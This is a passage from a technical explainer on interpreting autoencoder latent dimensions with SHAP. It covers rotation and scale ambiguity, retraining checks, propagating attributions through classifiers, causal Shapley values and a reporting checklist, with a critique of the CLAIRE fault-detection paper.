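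A latent dimension's sign and scale are also arbitrary. If the encoder outputs −x₁ and the decoder flips it back, every attribution changes sign and the beeswarm plot is mirrored. If the encoder outputs 2x₁ and the decoder halves it, the attributions double. Averaged over z₁ and z₂, both sensors score 0.40, but doubling z₁ raises the first sensor's score to 0.80, well above the second's.

Rotation can also reorder an averaged ranking like the one in CLAIRE. Suppose z₁ = x₁ + 0.6x₂ and z₂ = 0.6x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are sensors. The averaged scores are 0.40 for x₁ and 0.48 for x₂. After a 45-degree rotation they are 0.56 and 0.34, so the ranking reverses. Dividing each latent dimension by its standard deviation removes the effect of scale, but the ranking in this example still reverses.

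### Constraints that fix the axes

Researchers call a latent dimension identifiable if the data and the training method determine it, apart from some stated ambiguity such as its sign. What remains ambiguous depends on the constraints used.

| Constraint | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss only | Rotation, sign, scale and any other invertible linear mixing |
| Equal penalty on all squared weights | Rotation and sign |
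| A different penalty for each latent dimension | Sign |
| Standard normal prior | Sign, and often rotation |
| Sparse effects on the output | Order, and a separate rescaling or bending of each dimension |
| Pathway-limited connections | Mixing among dimensions of the same pathway |

The first three rows describe linear autoencoders. A penalty on squared weights fixes the scale because the penalty is larger when the encoder and decoder weights are unequal. With one input and one latent dimension, weights of 1 and 1 have squares that sum to 2, while weights of 2 and ½ give the same reconstruction but have squares that sum to 4.25. The penalty doesn't fix the rotation, because rotating the latent dimensions doesn't change the sum of squares.

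Reconstruction loss alone can't ensure that a linear autoencoder recovers the principal directions of the data. Kunin and colleagues proved that with an L2 penalty on the weights, an analyst can recover these directions by applying a singular value decomposition to the decoder's weights. The individual latent dimensions can still be arbitrary rotations of those directions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes this freedom by giving each latent dimension its own penalty strength.

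In a variational autoencoder, the standard normal prior roughly fixes the scale of the latent space but not its axes, because the distribution is unchanged by rotation. The encoder can favour some axes because it has a separate σ for each dimension. When these σ values differ, rotating the latent space correlates the noise across dimensions, which the usual encoder can't reproduce.

Many researchers hoped that stronger penalties would produce disentangled dimensions, each responding to one underlying factor such as an object's position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that data alone can't guarantee this. For any set of independent factors, there is another set with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. Both sets can generate exactly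 the same data, so a method that uses only the data can't identify the true one. The proof still allows a method to succeed in practice if the model's built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 variational autoencoders trained on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good runs. An analyst with unlabelled sensor data would therefore have no dependable way to pick the run with the most meaningful dimensions.

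Locatello and colleagues also found that the latent means μ were often correlated with one another even when the randomly drawn latent values were not. This matters for SHAP because analysts usually use it to explain the means.

Recent theory clarifies how far rotation remains a problem. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies a model for binary data that learns its prior instead of assuming a normal one. As the number of observed variables grows, the data determine the decoder up to a rotation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires different latent dimensions to move the output in perpendicular directions, and finds that the distribution of the latent values determines which rotations remain possible.

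*DSReg* (2026) concludes that when rotation leaves the latent distribution unchanged, the information needed to fix the axes must come from outside that distribution. One source is sparsity. In the two-sensor example, the decoder for z₁ and z₂ has two nonzero weights, while the decoder for u₁ and u₂ has four, so a penalty on nonzero weights would favour the first. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses a more general version of this idea in its proof that the data determine each latent dimension, except for the order of the dimensions and an invertible transformation of each one. That transformation could be cubing the value, which would still change the attributions considerably.

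Extra labels can also help. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes earlier proofs that use an observed variable that changes the distribution of each latent dimension. Here, that variable could be the machine's operating mode. Suppose z₁ and z₂ vary equally in one mode, but z₁ varies more in another. Then u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated in the first mode and correlated in the second, which shows that they are mixtures.

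### PAUSE: ranking dimensions by reconstruction

Some biologists fix the axes by limiting the encoder's connections. Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), in *PAUSE*, mainly used autoencoders in which each latent dimension represents a known biological pathway and receives input only from that pathway's genes. Rotating the axes to mix two pathways would require connections that the encoder doesn't have.

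PAUSE first asks which latent dimensions matter most for reconstruction. For an input x with latent values z, let ℓ(z) be the squared reconstruction error, and let b be a baseline such as all zeros or the average latent values. The attribution to dimension i is

φᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ, evaluated at b + α(z − b), dα

These attributions, computed with Integrated Gradients, sum to the change in error between b and z, and PAUSE averages them over the dataset to rank the dimensions. It then uses the same method to attribute each important dimension to genes. Integrated Gradients attributions, which SHAP's gradient explainer would estimate with a single background row, can differ from the Shapley values.

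Janizek and colleagues tested PAUSE's ranking of pathways by replacing the top pathways' latent values with their averages and measuring how fast the reconstruction error rose. They also retrained models using only the top pathways. On three single-cell datasets with ten data splits each, PAUSE did better in both tests than four other ways of ranking, including by the variance of each latent dimension and at random. It also did best in the replacement test on an ordinary variational autoencoder with no pathway limits.

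This makes PAUSE a good way to decide which dimensions to explain first, but its scores still change when the latent space is rotated. Suppose the two sensors have variances of 9 and 1. With a baseline of zeros, PAUSE attributes 90% of the reduction in error to z₁ and 10% to z₂. If the latent dimensions are u₁ and u₂ instead, each gets 50%. Flipping a dimension's sign or rescaling it doesn't change its score, because the decoder's gradient changes to compensate.

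Even with pathway limits, an encoder can mix dimensions within a pathway. One of their models had four latent dimensions for a pathway involved in activating T cells, a type of immune cell. The same two genes, *PTPRC* and *PTPN22*, had the largest attributions in all four. The first dimension rose with *PTPRC* and fell with *PTPN22*, while the second fell as either gene rose. Apart from signs, this resembles the rotated pair u₁ and u₂, so another training run might give each gene its own dimension. The second dimension separated stimulated cells from unstimulated ones and the first didn't, which suggests that the genes' combined activity was informative about stimulation and the difference between them was not. That biological finding doesn't depend on which axes the encoder learned.

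In brain samples from studies of Alzheimer's disease, the top-ranked latent dimension belonged to a pathway for energy production, and four of its top 20 genes encode parts of mitochondrial Complex I. The researchers reduced the activity of 13 related genes in worms that produce a toxic human protein linked to the disease, and each reduction delayed paralysis. This is much stronger evidence that the genes matter than the attributions alone, but it doesn't show that the same latent dimension would appear after retraining.

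### Explaining the whole latent vector

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, avoid choosing a dimension at all. For a test row x, they define a single output

g(y) = Σₖ fₖ(x) fₖ(y)

where fₖ is latent dimension k and y is any input, such as a masked version of x. This is the inner product of the two latent vectors. An analyst can pass g to SHAP like any other function with one output. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the separate latent dimensions, each multiplied by that dimension's value for x.

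Rotating both latent vectors doesn't change their inner product, so g and its attributions stay the same. At (2, 1), the original encoder's attributions are 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 for the first sensor and 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for the second. For the rotated encoder, the first sensor's attribution is 2.12 × 1.41 + (−0.71) × (−1.41), which is again 4, and the second's is again 1. The attributions sum to 5, the squared length of the latent vector minus a baseline of zero.

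Scale still matters. Doubling z₁ would quadruple the first sensor's attribution. So does the position of zero, since adding a constant to a latent dimension changes its weight in the sum. An analyst can remove both effects by subtracting each dimension's mean and using an inner product that includes the inverse of the latent covariance matrix C:

g(y) = f(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ f(y)

This is unchanged by any invertible linear mixing, but it gives low-variance dimensions as much influence as the others, so it can amplify noise.

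Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on encoders for images and heart recordings. Masking the highest-scoring features moved the latent vector much farther than masking random ones. They then compared encoders trained on handwritten digits for four tasks: reconstruction, removing noise, filling in missing parts, and classification. The average correlations between their attribution maps were only 0.31 to 0.44. Rotation can't explain these differences, so the encoders relied on different pixels. Encoders retrained on the same task might well agree more closely, though.

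The drawback of explaining the whole vector is that it doesn't show what any one dimension responds to. In an experiment to see how much this loses, 120 variational autoencoders designed for disentanglement were trained on each of two image datasets, and each latent dimension was explained separately with a gradient-based version of SHAP. The resulting attribution maps were hard to interpret, even in the models where the maps for different dimensions overlapped least. For example, one dimension relied on the inside of a square in one image but only on its edges in a similar image.

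Stronger disentanglement penalties barely reduced the overlap between attribution maps on one dataset and increased it on the other. This is probably because different factors can depend on the same pixels. For example, the edges of a shape reveal both its position and its size. An encoder can therefore have stable, meaningful latent dimensions whose attributions look almost alike.

### Evidence from brain scans and skin samples

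Published interpretations of latent spaces often rely on a single analysis. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on brain scans from 818 people, some healthy and others with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. The encoder outputs 311,296 numbers per scan, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers projected them onto three components and related each component to 116 brain regions.

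A region counted as significant if its relationship with a component could separate two groups of people with a worst-case error below 50%. The table gives the number of significant regions per component, across three layers of the encoder.

| Projection | Healthy vs Alzheimer's | Healthy vs mild impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 116 for the first two components, at most 3 for the third | 0 |
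| t-SNE (nonlinear) | 53 to 74 | 1 to 11 |
| UMAP (nonlinear) | 68 to 83 | at most 3 |
| Partial least squares (uses the diagnoses) | 116 | 116 |

For mild impairment, the number of regions ranges from none to all, depending on the method. Gorriz and colleagues attribute the high count for partial least squares to overfitting, because it uses the diagnoses to choose its components. They also warn that with 300 scans, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant, though it explains only about 1.2% of the variance. Many apparent links between latent components and brain regions shrank or disappeared after statistical correction.

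The study shows that an analyst can get very different anatomical interpretations of a latent space by choosing different axes. It doesn't test attributions for the encoder, because it used SHAP only to explain a separate model that predicted reconstruction error from the brain regions.

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*, measured reliability more directly, but with only 12 skin samples, four each from healthy people, people with eczema and people with unexplained chronic itch. They adapted XOmiVAE to compress 2,000 genes into four latent dimensions and listed 201 genes associated with the itch condition. They couldn't compute Deep SHAP for their version, so they scored genes using encoder weights, correlations with the latent dimensions and differences in gene activity.

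They then repeated the whole analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The median overlap with the original list was 0.11, measured as the number of shared genes divided by the number in either list. 7,149 different genes made the list at least once, and only 5 of the original 201 appeared in at least 80% of the resamples. SHAP rankings from three simpler classifiers trained on the same data shared no genes with the list, even among their top 100.

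Zou and colleagues trace much of the instability to an earlier step that selected genes by comparing the groups, so rotation probably isn't the main cause. In one of those comparisons, the number of genes found ranged from 50 to 903 depending on which sample was left out. The latent space as a whole was more robust than the gene list. A classifier based on it still separated the itch samples from healthy skin when the researchers repeated every step without the sample being tested, and only 2% of analyses with shuffled labels performed as well.

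### Comparing retrained encoders

An analyst can find out whether a particular encoder's dimensions are stable by training it again.

1. Train at least five autoencoders on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Check that their reconstruction errors are similar.
2. Run every encoder on the same held-out rows. For each pair of encoders, match the latent dimensions by their correlations, allowing changes of order and sign.
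3. Align the latent spaces with a rotation and match them again.
4. Compute attributions with the same masker, background rows and feature orders for every encoder, since a new background would add variation of its own. Apply the alignment to the attributions and compare them.

For the third step, subtract the means and rescale each latent space so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. This removes every linear difference except rotation and reflection. Let A and B be the rescaled latent values from two encoders, with one column per row of data. The best alignment is the matrix Q that makes QB as close as possible to A in squared error. An analyst can find it with a singular value decomposition:

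ABᵀ = USVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ

An alignment with many dimensions can fit noise because it has many adjustable parameters. A rotation of 64 dimensions, for example, has 2,016 adjustable angles. It is therefore best to estimate the rotation Q on some rows and measure the agreement on others.

The fourth step doesn't require any extra SHAP runs. After rescaling the attributions in the same way as the latent values, the analyst multiplies them by Q:

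aligned φᵢₖ = Σₗ Qₖₗ φᵢₗ

where φᵢₗ is feature i's attribution for rescaled dimension l of the second encoder. This relies on linearity, so anyone using SHAP's kernel explainer would first have to raise its ten-feature limit, which keeps different features for different dimensions.

In the two-sensor example, z₁ and u₁ have a correlation of only 0.71 before alignment, but afterward the latent values and the attributions match exactly. With real encoders, the analyst can compare the aligned attributions by their correlation and by how many of their top ten features they share.

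If the dimensions match without rotation, the analyst can reasonably name them and explain them one at a time. If they match only after rotation, the latent space is stable but its axes are arbitrary. The analyst could explain the whole latent vector or choose axes by a fixed rule, such as the principal components of the reconstructed data. If they don't match even after rotation, the encoders may differ in a nonlinear way or have learned different things, and the attributions describe only the encoder that produced them.

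Two training runs can produce matching latent values but different attributions under independent masking, because each run may rely on a different one of two near-identical sensors. An engineer who plans to replace one of those sensors needs to know which one the deployed encoder uses, and averaging the attributions over runs would hide this.

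## Do latent attributions explain the final decision?

A latent dimension is usually an intermediate result, even if it reappears every time the encoder is retrained. In many systems a classifier takes all the latent dimensions and predicts, for example, whether a product is faulty or which disease a patient has. People who attribute latent dimensions to input features often want to explain that prediction, or even the fault or disease itself. An engineer looking at a bearing's temperature reading might make any of these claims:

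- The temperature reading raises latent dimension 0.
- A higher value of latent dimension 0 makes the classifier more likely to predict a fault.
- The temperature reading makes the whole system more likely to predict a fault.
- A hot bearing causes faults.

Running SHAP on the encoder supports only the claim about the latent dimension. It doesn't show how the classifier uses that dimension or what happens inside the machine.

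### When the classifier cancels a sensor

A sensor can dominate the latent dimensions and still have no effect on the prediction. Suppose an encoder has two latent dimensions,

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁

and the classifier's score is z₁ − z₂. The table shows the attributions at (1, 1) with a single background row of zeros.

| Output | Value | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
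| z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both latent dimensions, summed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Classifier's score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The summed latent attributions put x₁ first, but the score is just x₂. The classifier subtracts x₁ out completely.

Real systems could easily do something similar. If x₁ is the load on a machine, it probably affects many sensors, so an autoencoder has to encode it to reconstruct the data. A fault classifier may then subtract the effect of load, because a heavily loaded machine isn't necessarily faulty.

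An input with a small latent attribution can also have a large effect on the final score. If z₁ = x₁, z₂ = 0.1x₂ and the score is z₁ + 50z₂, then x₂'s latent attribution at (1, 1) is a tenth of x₁'s, but its effect on the score is five times as large.

With a linear classifier, the analyst can correct for this without running SHAP again. If the score is c + Σₖ aₖzₖ, then by linearity feature i's attribution for the score is

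φᵢ = Σₖ aₖφᵢₖ

where φᵢₖ is its attribution for latent dimension k. In the cancellation example the weights are 1 and −1, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and 1 − 0 = 1 for x₂. The calculation needs the signs of the attributions. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value has already thrown them away, so no weighting of such rankings can reliably recover the right answer.

### CLAIRE's conclusions

In CLAIRE, Ghahramani and Zhou apply SHAP to the encoder, but a separate support vector machine makes the predictions. They still present the attributions as an explanation of the system's "internal decision logic" and use them to look for the "true root causes of faults". They also conclude from positive attributions that higher readings of feature 13 make the system more likely to class a product as faulty.

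That last conclusion doesn't follow, because a positive attribution only means that the feature raised a latent dimension. The support vector machine scores a product by comparing its latent values z with the latent values z′ of stored training products. It measures their similarity as

K(z, z′) = exp(−γ|z − z′|²)

where γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Only distances matter here, so flipping the sign of every latent dimension would reverse every attribution without changing a single prediction.

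Even if the signs were fixed, raising a latent dimension could move a product toward or away from the faulty ones. With γ = 1 and a stored faulty product at z = 1, a sensor that raises z from 1 to 2 gets a positive attribution but reduces the similarity to that faulty product from 1 to 0.37.

The comparison between faulty and successful products has a different weakness. In a linear latent dimension, a sensor has larger attributions in faulty products when its readings there are farther from the background mean, which an engineer could see from the raw data. Even if the fault made those readings unusual, the classifier might not rely on them.

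The class labels are also inconsistent. When Ghahramani and Zhou describe the data, 1 means success and 0 means failure, but in their SHAP analysis Class 1 means failure. UCI, the archive that hosts the SECOM data, codes a pass as −1 and a fail as 1. The SHAP analysis matches this coding, so the earlier description is probably a slip. If the description is correct, features 13, 24 and 12 stand out in good products.

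CLAIRE's results do support the narrower conclusions that the top-ranked features affect the encoder's output and that the latent dimensions seem to carry a lot of information about faults. On the SECOM data, Ghahramani and Zhou projected the latent values onto the line that best separated the two classes. The separation index was 4.03 for CLAIRE and below 0.5 for the ordinary and variational autoencoders they compared it with. CLAIRE's accuracy was 0.94, against 0.86 for the ordinary autoencoder, but always guessing "pass" would be right for 93.4% of the full dataset, according to *A cost sensitivity framework for machine learning model selection*.

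The classification term in CLAIRE's training loss also favored encodings that kept information about faults. A feature that strongly affects CLAIRE's latent dimensions is therefore more likely to affect the prediction than it would be in an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. But that term came from a neural classifier used during training, and the support vector machine that replaced it may use the latent dimensions differently.

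Ghahramani and Zhou are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they describe the attributions as a bridge to diagnosis that needs expert insight. That description is fair for a list of sensors worth investigating.

### Explaining the encoder and classifier together

The simplest way to explain the prediction is to give SHAP a single function that runs the encoder on the sensor readings, passes the latent values to the classifier and returns the classifier's score. This would mean replacing one function in CLAIRE's published procedure. It is best to return the score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because the decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

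Including the classifier in the explanation adds a modest amount of computation. A support vector machine that stores 1,000 training products needs about 64,000 multiplications to compare them with a new product on 64 latent dimensions. The encoder needs about 72,000, so adding the classifier nearly doubles the work. The analyst then gets one set of attributions instead of 64. Rotating the latent space or flipping its signs doesn't change these attributions, as long as the classifier is adjusted to give the same scores.

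The other approach is to explain each stage separately and then combine the results. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposed G-DeepSHAP, which extends the calculation behind SHAP's deep explainer to chains of different models. For one background row b, it works as follows.

1. Attribute the change in the classifier's score to the latent dimensions. Call dimension k's share ψₖ.
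2. Attribute the change in each latent dimension to the input features, which gives φᵢₖ.
3. Divide each ψₖ by the change in that latent dimension, multiply by φᵢₖ, and add up over the dimensions:

φᵢ = Σₖ φᵢₖ × ψₖ / [zₖ(x) − zₖ(b)]

If a latent dimension hasn't changed, the method sets its term to zero. It then averages the results over the background rows. In the cancellation example, z₁ rises by 2 and contributes 2 to the score, while z₂ rises by 1 and contributes −1. The ratios of contribution to change are 1 and −1, so x₁ gets 1 − 1 = 0 and x₂ gets 1.

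The final attributions always add up to the change in the score. They equal the Shapley values if every stage is linear, but can differ otherwise. Suppose the only latent dimension is z = x₁ − x₂, and the score is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), z is 0 at both points, so G-DeepSHAP gives both sensors zero. Their Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and −½ for x₂, because changing x₁ alone raises the score to 1, and then changing x₂ brings it back to 0.

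Chen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for speed. In the test most like CLAIRE, a convolutional network extracted features from images of handwritten digits, and separate boosted trees used those features to recognise zeros. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that treat the whole chain as a black box. When the researchers hid the top 10% of pixels, G-DeepSHAP's rankings predicted the change in output better than those from SHAP's kernel method, and about as well as those from IME, a slower method based on sampling.

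They also simulated a bank that uses a fraud score and a credit score from outside companies. Explaining only the bank's model showed that both scores mattered, which wouldn't help an applicant much. Propagating the attributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. Each company could calculate its own part without revealing its model, provided they all used the same background rows.

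Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and finding leads to investigate, but suggest running exact methods to completion for high-stakes decisions. They used it with linear models, neural networks and trees. It can also use attributions from other methods if they add up correctly, so an analyst could apply the permutation explainer to CLAIRE's support vector machine. One forward-and-back pass over 64 latent dimensions needs only 129 coalitions. The first step is useful on its own because it shows which latent dimensions the classifier relied on. For a system with a few hundred sensors, though, running SHAP on the combined function is usually practical and avoids the extra approximation.

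### What a root-cause claim needs

Attributions for the final score still describe the model, which may need a sensor to predict well even when that sensor is unrelated to the fault.

Suppose a thermometer on a bearing reads x₁ = h + r, where h is heat from a developing fault and r is the room temperature. A second thermometer reads only the room temperature, x₂ = r. The best fault score is x₁ − x₂, which equals h. On a hot day with a healthy bearing, h is 0 and both thermometers read 3 above average. The score is 0, but independent masking gives attributions of 3 and −3. Conditional masking reduces them to 0.75 and −0.75 if h and r are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Either way, the room thermometer gets a nonzero attribution, although room temperature is unrelated to faults. Warming the room would raise both readings equally and leave the score unchanged.

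Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves a prediction by removing noise from another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives exact attributions for a similar two-feature model. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) summarizes that result as showing that many popular explanation methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this property can't answer causal questions. The attributions in the thermometer example are right about the model, which does use x₂, but they aren't a reason to send an engineer to fix the air conditioning.

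A sensor strongly associated with faults may measure a symptom rather than a cause. A failing bearing gets hot, so its temperature predicts the failure, but cooling the bearing might not repair it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include real causes in the calculation. Heskes and colleagues, like Janzing and colleagues, define v(S) by setting the known features instead of observing them. But Janzing and colleagues overwrite only the model's inputs, while Heskes and colleagues set the true features, so setting one also changes whatever it affects in the real world.

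The table applies this to the earlier two-sensor example, in which z = x₁, the correlation is 0.8 and both sensors read 1. It shows the attribution to x₂, which the encoder ignores. The two attributions sum to 1, so x₁ gets the rest.

| Why the sensors are correlated | Independent masking | Conditional masking | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
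| A hidden cause affects both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four situations can produce the same data, so the analyst can't tell from the data alone which row is right. The analyst has to supply a causal order, at least for groups of features. Within each group, the analyst also has to say whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

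If x₂ affects x₁, an analyst can also choose to share the credit using only the order in which the cause comes first. This asymmetric version gives x₂ 0.8 and x₁ 0.2, which may suit someone tracing a fault to its origin. But the result depends heavily on the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues give an example with two independent yes-or-no features, where the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Without an assumed order, both features get ¼ when the output is 1. Assuming that the first precedes the second changes this to 0 and ½, even if the causal link has zero strength.

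One test of causal Shapley values used a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from the date and the weather, and assumed that the season affects the weather. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Independent masking gave nearly the same explanation for both days, mostly temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, and their explanations differed because 13°C is cool for early October but warm for December.

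Causal Shapley values are an improvement if the causal assumptions are right, but they still explain f, the model's output. They can show that changing the season would change the predicted rentals. To show what causes a fault, the analyst needs a causal model that includes the fault.

Such knowledge is often missing, so some researchers try to learn the causal structure from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this before calculating attributions, then weights features by their estimated direct and indirect effects. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) selects the most important variables with SHAP, then applies five causal discovery algorithms to them. This makes causal analysis a separate step, but selecting variables first can exclude the real cause. If a blocked pipe raises the pressure and the model uses only the pressure,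 SHAP with independent masking gives the flow through the pipe zero attribution, so the flow may be left out of the causal analysis. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) uses SHAP for feature importance and separately traces an unusual reading back through a causal graph to look for its source, though errors in the graph can lead it to the wrong one.

### Testing each claim

To test a claim about the encoder or the whole system, the analyst can change a sensor's reading and run the model again. In the cancellation example, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 alters both latent dimensions but leaves the score at 1. Changing x₂ to 0 lowers the score to 0. Recording the latent values and the score in the same run lets the analyst check whether a change in the latent values also changes the classifier's score.

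Because changed inputs may be unrealistic, some researchers remove the top-ranked features from the training data and retrain the model. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, although it takes a lot of computation. It is better suited to testing what information the features carry than which features a particular model uses. If one of two near-identical sensors is removed, the retrained model can use the other, so its accuracy barely falls even if the original model relied entirely on the removed one.

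To test a claim about the classifier, the analyst can replace one latent dimension with its value from other rows and see how the score changes. Withnell and colleagues did something similar when they disrupted the top latent dimensions in XOmiVAE. A large change shows that the classifier uses the dimension. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may still use the dimension. For example, if the score is the larger of z₁ and z₂, and both are equal, lowering only one of them has no effect.

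*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a related problem in sparse autoencoders, where SHAP's rankings of features disagreed with the effects measured by intervention. According to the study, when a removal has no visible effect, the effect may be spread over many features, each changing too little to detect. Removing latent dimensions in groups as well as one at a time would help reveal such effects.

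An analyst can check the whole procedure by planting a signal in the data, so that the right answer is known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, and recommended simulations that resemble the application. For a factory, the analyst could take real sensor rows, add a fault signal to three chosen sensors in some of them, train the encoder and classifier, and see where those sensors rank in the attributions. The analyst should first check that the trained system uses the planted signal, because otherwise a low rank might be correct.

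*XAI-TRIS* provides a harder version with images, including nonlinear tasks in which the important pixels are known and different kinds of background noise create suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used it to test PatternLocal, which fits a simple linear model near one input and then converts its weights into a pattern that reduces the attribution to suppressors. PatternLocal consistently gave fewer false positives than other methods. It is therefore promising for finding features related to a fault, but an engineer trying to learn which inputs the model uses would still want to see the suppressors.

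CLAIRE's root-cause claim could have been tested this way, because the Tennessee Eastman data come from a simulator. The disturbance that produced each fault is known, so it would be possible to check whether the top-ranked features trace back to it.

To support a claim about a real factory, an engineer has to intervene in the process itself, for example by changing the pressure in a chamber, and not just change the recorded number. Assigning the change to products at random makes it unlikely that some other difference explains the result. If 6.6% of products normally fail, as in SECOM, the engineer would need about 670 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the failure rate. The worm experiments by Janizek and colleagues were an intervention of this kind in biology.

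### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that the feature matters more than another in the real-world process. Standard attributions support none of these claims without strong extra assumptions. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to make such assumptions visible. The table shows what each item could mean for a study of an encoder.

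| Item | What an encoder study should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The encoder, its training data and its loss, and whether SHAP explains one latent dimension, the whole latent vector or the classifier's score |
| 2. Features and display | The sensors and any grouping, whether attributions keep their signs, and how the study averages them over latent dimensions |
| 3. Background | Which rows were eligible, how many the study used and how it chose them |
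| 4. Value function | Independent or conditional masking, and how the study estimated any conditional distribution |
| 5. Coalitions | The explainer and the number of feature orders or sampled coalitions |
| 6. Properties | For example, whether attributions add up correctly and whether a sensor the encoder ignores must get zero |
| 7. Approximation | Random seeds, and how much results vary between runs |
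| 8. Sanity check | Whether attributions change when the encoder's weights are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | How outputs respond when top-ranked sensors change, and how attributions respond to small changes in the input |
| 10. Known problems | For example, correlated sensors, unrealistic inputs and causal misreadings |

An alternative version of the sanity check retrains the model on shuffled labels, which would have no effect on an autoencoder trained without labels. Shuffling each sensor's column before retraining would be a reasonable substitute, because it destroys the correlations that the autoencoder normally uses.

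A report can cover all ten items in one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey do in a worked example about credit risk. They give the number of background rows, 1,000, and warn that two of the features have a correlation of 0.71. By this standard, Ghahramani and Zhou describe the encoder, the masker and the averaging well, but they leave out the number of background rows, the variation between runs, and any test of the attributions against the encoder's behaviour.

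Because the checklist covers attribution in general, an encoder study should also report how well the latent dimensions and their attributions match after retraining. It should say whether each conclusion is about a latent dimension, the classifier, the final prediction or the real world, and name the test that supports it.
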